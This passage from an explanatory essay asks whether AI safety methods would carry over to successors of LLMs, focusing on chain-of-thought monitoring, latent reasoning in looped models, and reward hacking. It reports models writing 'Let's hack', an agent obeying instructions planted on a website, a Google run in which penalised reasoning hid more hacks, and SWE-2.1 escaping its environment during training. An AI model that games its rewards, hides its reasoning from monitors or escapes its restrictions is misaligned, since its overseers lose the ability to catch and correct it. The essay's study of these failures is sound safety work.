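Pachocki and Kaplan want such measures for safety, so that companies can agree on when to slow down. But a measure based on perplexity could not detect a successor that did not assign probabilities to text, such as one of LeCun's world models, because such a system would have no perplexity.

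Kaplan also says that algorithmic progress has contributed more than anything else to the growth of model capabilities in recent years. This partly supports the research reading, because if better methods matter more than bigger computers, AI researchers who find better methods can have a large effect. It also weakens that reading, because LLMs have absorbed those improvements so far, and a company that can keep improving its present system has less reason to risk money on a replacement. Marblestone doubts for a related reason that LLMs will get outside their own paradigm.

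Repeated improvements to LLMs could still add up to a replacement for them. Linear attention has already replaced full attention in most of Kimi K3's layers, and the team of sixteen improved a close relative of that mechanism. Agents might go on to redesign the remaining layers, then the way the model stores what it learns, and later the training itself. There might be no clear point at which a successor replaced the LLM. Under the definition based on pretraining, the result would still be an LLM as long as its training began with predicting text, even if little else of the 2017 design remained.

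Faster research might also make unusual projects more attractive. A scientist may be unwilling to spend a year on an idea that will probably fail, but can easily let an agent spend a week on it. If research, including the search for new designs, now runs twice as fast as before, three calendar years would contain six years of research at the old speed. Scott Alexander's estimate of the chance of a transformer-sized invention in that time would then rise from 25% to 40% (6/15).

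The second assumption is doubtful because the measured acceleration comes from well-defined tasks. Computing power is also limited, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If a laboratory has enough computing power for 100 serious experiments a month, ten times as many proposals will not let it run more. The laboratory would gain much more from choosing the right 100, but the models did worst in TASTE on this kind of decision.

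A stronger test of the research reading would use a model trained only on text from before 2017. Researchers could give it the computing power and designs of that time, including LSTMs, and see whether it invents something as useful as the transformer. Epoch AI's experiment was a small version of this. Success in the full test would be strong evidence that LLMs can find a successor as well as refine themselves. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a model trained without the last nine years of text and code might be too weak.

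## Would safety methods survive a change of model?

If people or AI agents find a better backend, the companies that install it will need to know whether it is safe. Researchers developed many of today's safety methods on LLMs, and some rely on features that a successor may lack. For example, LLMs write much of their reasoning in words that people can read.

### Why the reasoning is readable

A transformer can carry a result from its last layer back to its first only by writing it as a token. Suppose a network has 100 layers, and each layer can do one step of a calculation in which every step needs the previous result. A 1,000-step calculation then takes at least ten passes through the network, with at least nine written tokens to carry results between passes. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a transformer must use its chain of thought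 as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks.

This explains why the model writes something, but not why people can understand it. Korbak and colleagues attribute this readability to pretraining. A model that has learned from human writing tends to keep using words in their ordinary senses, even when reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer. This tendency is not guaranteed to last, and in some earlier experiments such rewards made models drift from readable English.

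Models also write out reasoning that they could do internally. Developers can learn from this reasoning too, but it is less dependable because further training can weaken the habit of writing it out without making the model less capable.

### What developers can notice

Developers can have an automated monitor read the chain of thought and flag anything suspicious before the agent acts. Korbak and colleagues report that models exploiting a flaw in their training have written "Let's hack". An agent that obeyed instructions planted on a website wrote that it was transferring money because of those instructions. Without that explanation, the payment might have looked routine. Written reasoning can also reveal that a test has a bug or that the model has realised it is being tested.

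Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, reports that OpenAI caught misaligned behaviour in this way while training a model. But a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that a model is safe, because the model may have done the relevant reasoning internally. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that monitoring can fail even on tasks that a model cannot do without writing out its reasoning. The study covered only harmless behaviour, in models of up to 31 billion weights. The result is still a problem for the argument from working memory. That argument shows that some of the reasoning must appear in the text, but not that the important part will.

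### Google's accidental penalty

A developer who sees a model planning to cheat may want to penalise the plan. Google did this by accident in a small training run that was not part of any released model, when a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results.

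| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks mentioned in the model's reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, while unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would have thought the model was improving.

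In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model went on mentioning hacks about as often as before. Penalising the reasoning therefore probably caused the change, though one small run can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the result to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues had warned about this kind of training 15 months earlier.

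### Reasoning in internal numbers

A backend could reason without writing by passing its internal numbers from one step to the next. Researchers call this latent reasoning, or "neuralese". It is attractive because a token holds very little information. Choosing one token from 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits, whereas a list of 2,048 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes up 32,768 bits. A monitor could read the list, but the list would contain no words.

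Some LLMs already do a limited amount of this. A looped transformer runs through its layers several times before it writes a token, feeding the last layer's output back into the first. One version of Ouro, a small model from ByteDance, runs through its 48 layers four times, so it computes as deeply as an ordinary transformer with 192 layers.

In September, The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses this technique. Jakub Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and according to Hashim he did not deny that the model used loops. In a statement reprinted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worries less about Astra itself than about developers extending the technique until models reason almost entirely in internal numbers.

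In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) measured how loops affect the monitorability of small open models. They gave each model a hint and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that the model had used it. If a model gets 40% of questions right without the hint and 80% with it, at least half of its correct answers with the hint are due to the hint. If the monitor detects the hint's influence in 30% of all the correct answers given with the hint, the score is 0.30/0.50, or 60%.

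More loops lowered the score on three of eight kinds of task, in tests where the prompt discouraged openness. But looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI reported a substantial drop in monitorability for Astra. Their results don't show whether loops caused that drop, since a more capable model may need to write less.

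Other evidence also suggests that capability matters. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) assessed monitorability indirectly, by measuring how well a model reasons without writing and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Lower perplexity and some changes of architecture improved reasoning without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by models could increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. Only eight months earlier, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had reported that leading models had little control over their chains of thought.

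draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity do more without written reasoning. If draganover is right, the perplexity figures that Pachocki wants companies to track may also give some warning that chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less useful.

Developers may be able to reverse some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. For example, if an observer thinks two outputs are equally likely and becomes certain of one after reading the reasoning, it has supplied one bit of information. This training made reasoning more informative again in three models that the researchers had made harder to monitor. The researchers do not yet know whether the gain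 survives further training.

### Which methods would carry over?

The table sorts the main safety methods by what they rely on. The last two columns are judgements, because no successor exists to test the methods on.

| Method | What it relies on | JEPA-style system | System trained only on experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values picked up from human text | Pretraining on human writing | No, unless an LLM sets its goals | No |
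| Instructions and written rules | Understanding language and training to follow it | Only through a language component | Only once it has learned language |
| Monitoring written reasoning | Reasoning that passes through words | No | No, unless its design requires writing |
| Interpretability tools | Access to the network's internal numbers | Partly | Partly |
| Permissions and restricted environments | Control over what the system can reach | Yes | Yes |
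| Tests of finished work | Results that people or programs can check | Yes | Yes |

Researchers use interpretability tools to work out what a network is doing from its internal activity. The method that recovered the Othello board from a model's activity could probably recover an object's position from a JEPA, but a tool that translates internal activity into likely next tokens would not work, because a JEPA does not predict next tokens.

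Looped models show how much even a smaller design change can matter to safety methods. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) could read a provisional next token after every loop, because each loop ends at the point where the model normally produces its output. In six of the eight models they studied, between 76% and 89% of the tokens in an answer were settled after the first loop. But they cite Wang and Reid's finding that a different tool failed at the boundaries between Ouro's loops and worked across only about two loops in another model.

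LeCun argues that developers could control his kind of system by adding guardrails to the cost function it minimises when choosing actions, such as a large penalty for moving a blade near a person. Unlike a written instruction, these penalties would directly determine which plan the system chose. But the system must calculate them from its own representation of the world. If that representation is distorted, a guardrail could fail, just as a planner chooses badly when its representation almost ignores the block a robot has to move.

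Permissions and tests transfer best because they apply to what a system does, not how it reasons. A limit on the force of a robot's motor works whichever model controls the robot. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes layers of semantic, physical and operational safeguards, and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. Removing one layer makes the others more important. SWE-2.1's escapes during training are a good reason not to rely on permissions alone.

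A drop-in replacement could also hide the loss of a safeguard. The new backend might reason in internal numbers and write an English explanation only because the harness has a place for one. The logs would look normal, and the old monitor would keep running on text that had little to do with the decisions. Korbak and colleagues suggest changing the written reasoning to see whether the final answer changes. If it rarely does, the system probably didn't use the text to reach its answer.

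### Does work on language models help with their successors?

Byrnes thinks we can infer little from the good behaviour of present LLMs about the systems he expects to replace them. In his work on brain-like AI, he divides the brain into a large part that learns during life and a smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that supplies innate drives. The developers of a brain-like system would have to write a reward function that does the job of those drives. Nobody knows how to write one that reliably produces concern for other people, so Byrnes studies how human social instincts work, hoping that developers could build in something similar.

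His argument depends on a difference between imitation and learning from reward. Training an LLM to predict a thousand stories in which people return lost wallets makes it more likely to write about people returning wallets and, as an agent, to return them itself. A system driven by reward learns from the same stories that people tend to return wallets. It can use that fact for any purpose that earns reward, including getting a wallet back after leaving it somewhere as bait. On this view, developers have been able to make LLMs helpful with fairly modest further training because the models had already learned most of the necessary behaviour by imitation.

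Adam Marblestone agrees about the difference and sees it as a reason to be glad LLMs came first. He told Transformer that models trained on human text seem to inherit an approximation of human values, which developers can adjust to make the models honest, helpful and harmless. He said we may have "dodged a bullet" by building products on these models instead of on systems that learn from a blank slate. He thinks an AI based on neuroscience could be quite dangerous.

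Transformer illustrates the danger with an early OpenAI experiment in which agents trained by reinforcement learning controlled boats in a racing game. The designers wanted the agents to race but rewarded them for points, which the game gave for hitting targets. Instead of finishing the race, the agents drove in circles and collected points.

The boats also suggest that research on one kind of system can be useful for another. They were trained without human text, yet the problem they illustrate has returned in LLMs, as Google's training run shows. Google's finding about penalties probably applies more widely. If training penalizes the visible signs of a fault, a system can stop showing the signs while still having the fault, whether those signs are words in a chain of thought or readings from an interpretability tool.

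LLMs are also becoming less purely imitative as developers use more reinforcement learning, so they may share more of the problem that Byrnes describes. This makes present models less reassuring than Marblestone's remark suggests, but it makes research on them more relevant to their successor. The degree of relevance depends on how that successor is developed. If it develops from LLMs through a series of changes and still begins with human text, developers can check at each change which safety methods still work. If it learns entirely from its own experience, as Silver intends, developers would have to find another source for its values before they had any experience with such a system.

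LLM agents could help study such a system before anyone deployed it. But people would probably still have to decide which studies to run, given the models' poor choices in *TASTE*.

Some researchers would prefer to keep agents that reason in language, even if another design performed better. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers consider whether to go ahead with an architecture whose reasoning people can't monitor, and explain the decision publicly if they release the model. Commercial pressure favors loops, which can get more performance out of a smaller and cheaper model. Companies that used them could charge less than a competitor that avoided them. For this reason, Zvi Mowshowitz has suggested that laws may be necessary to prevent a "race to the bottom".
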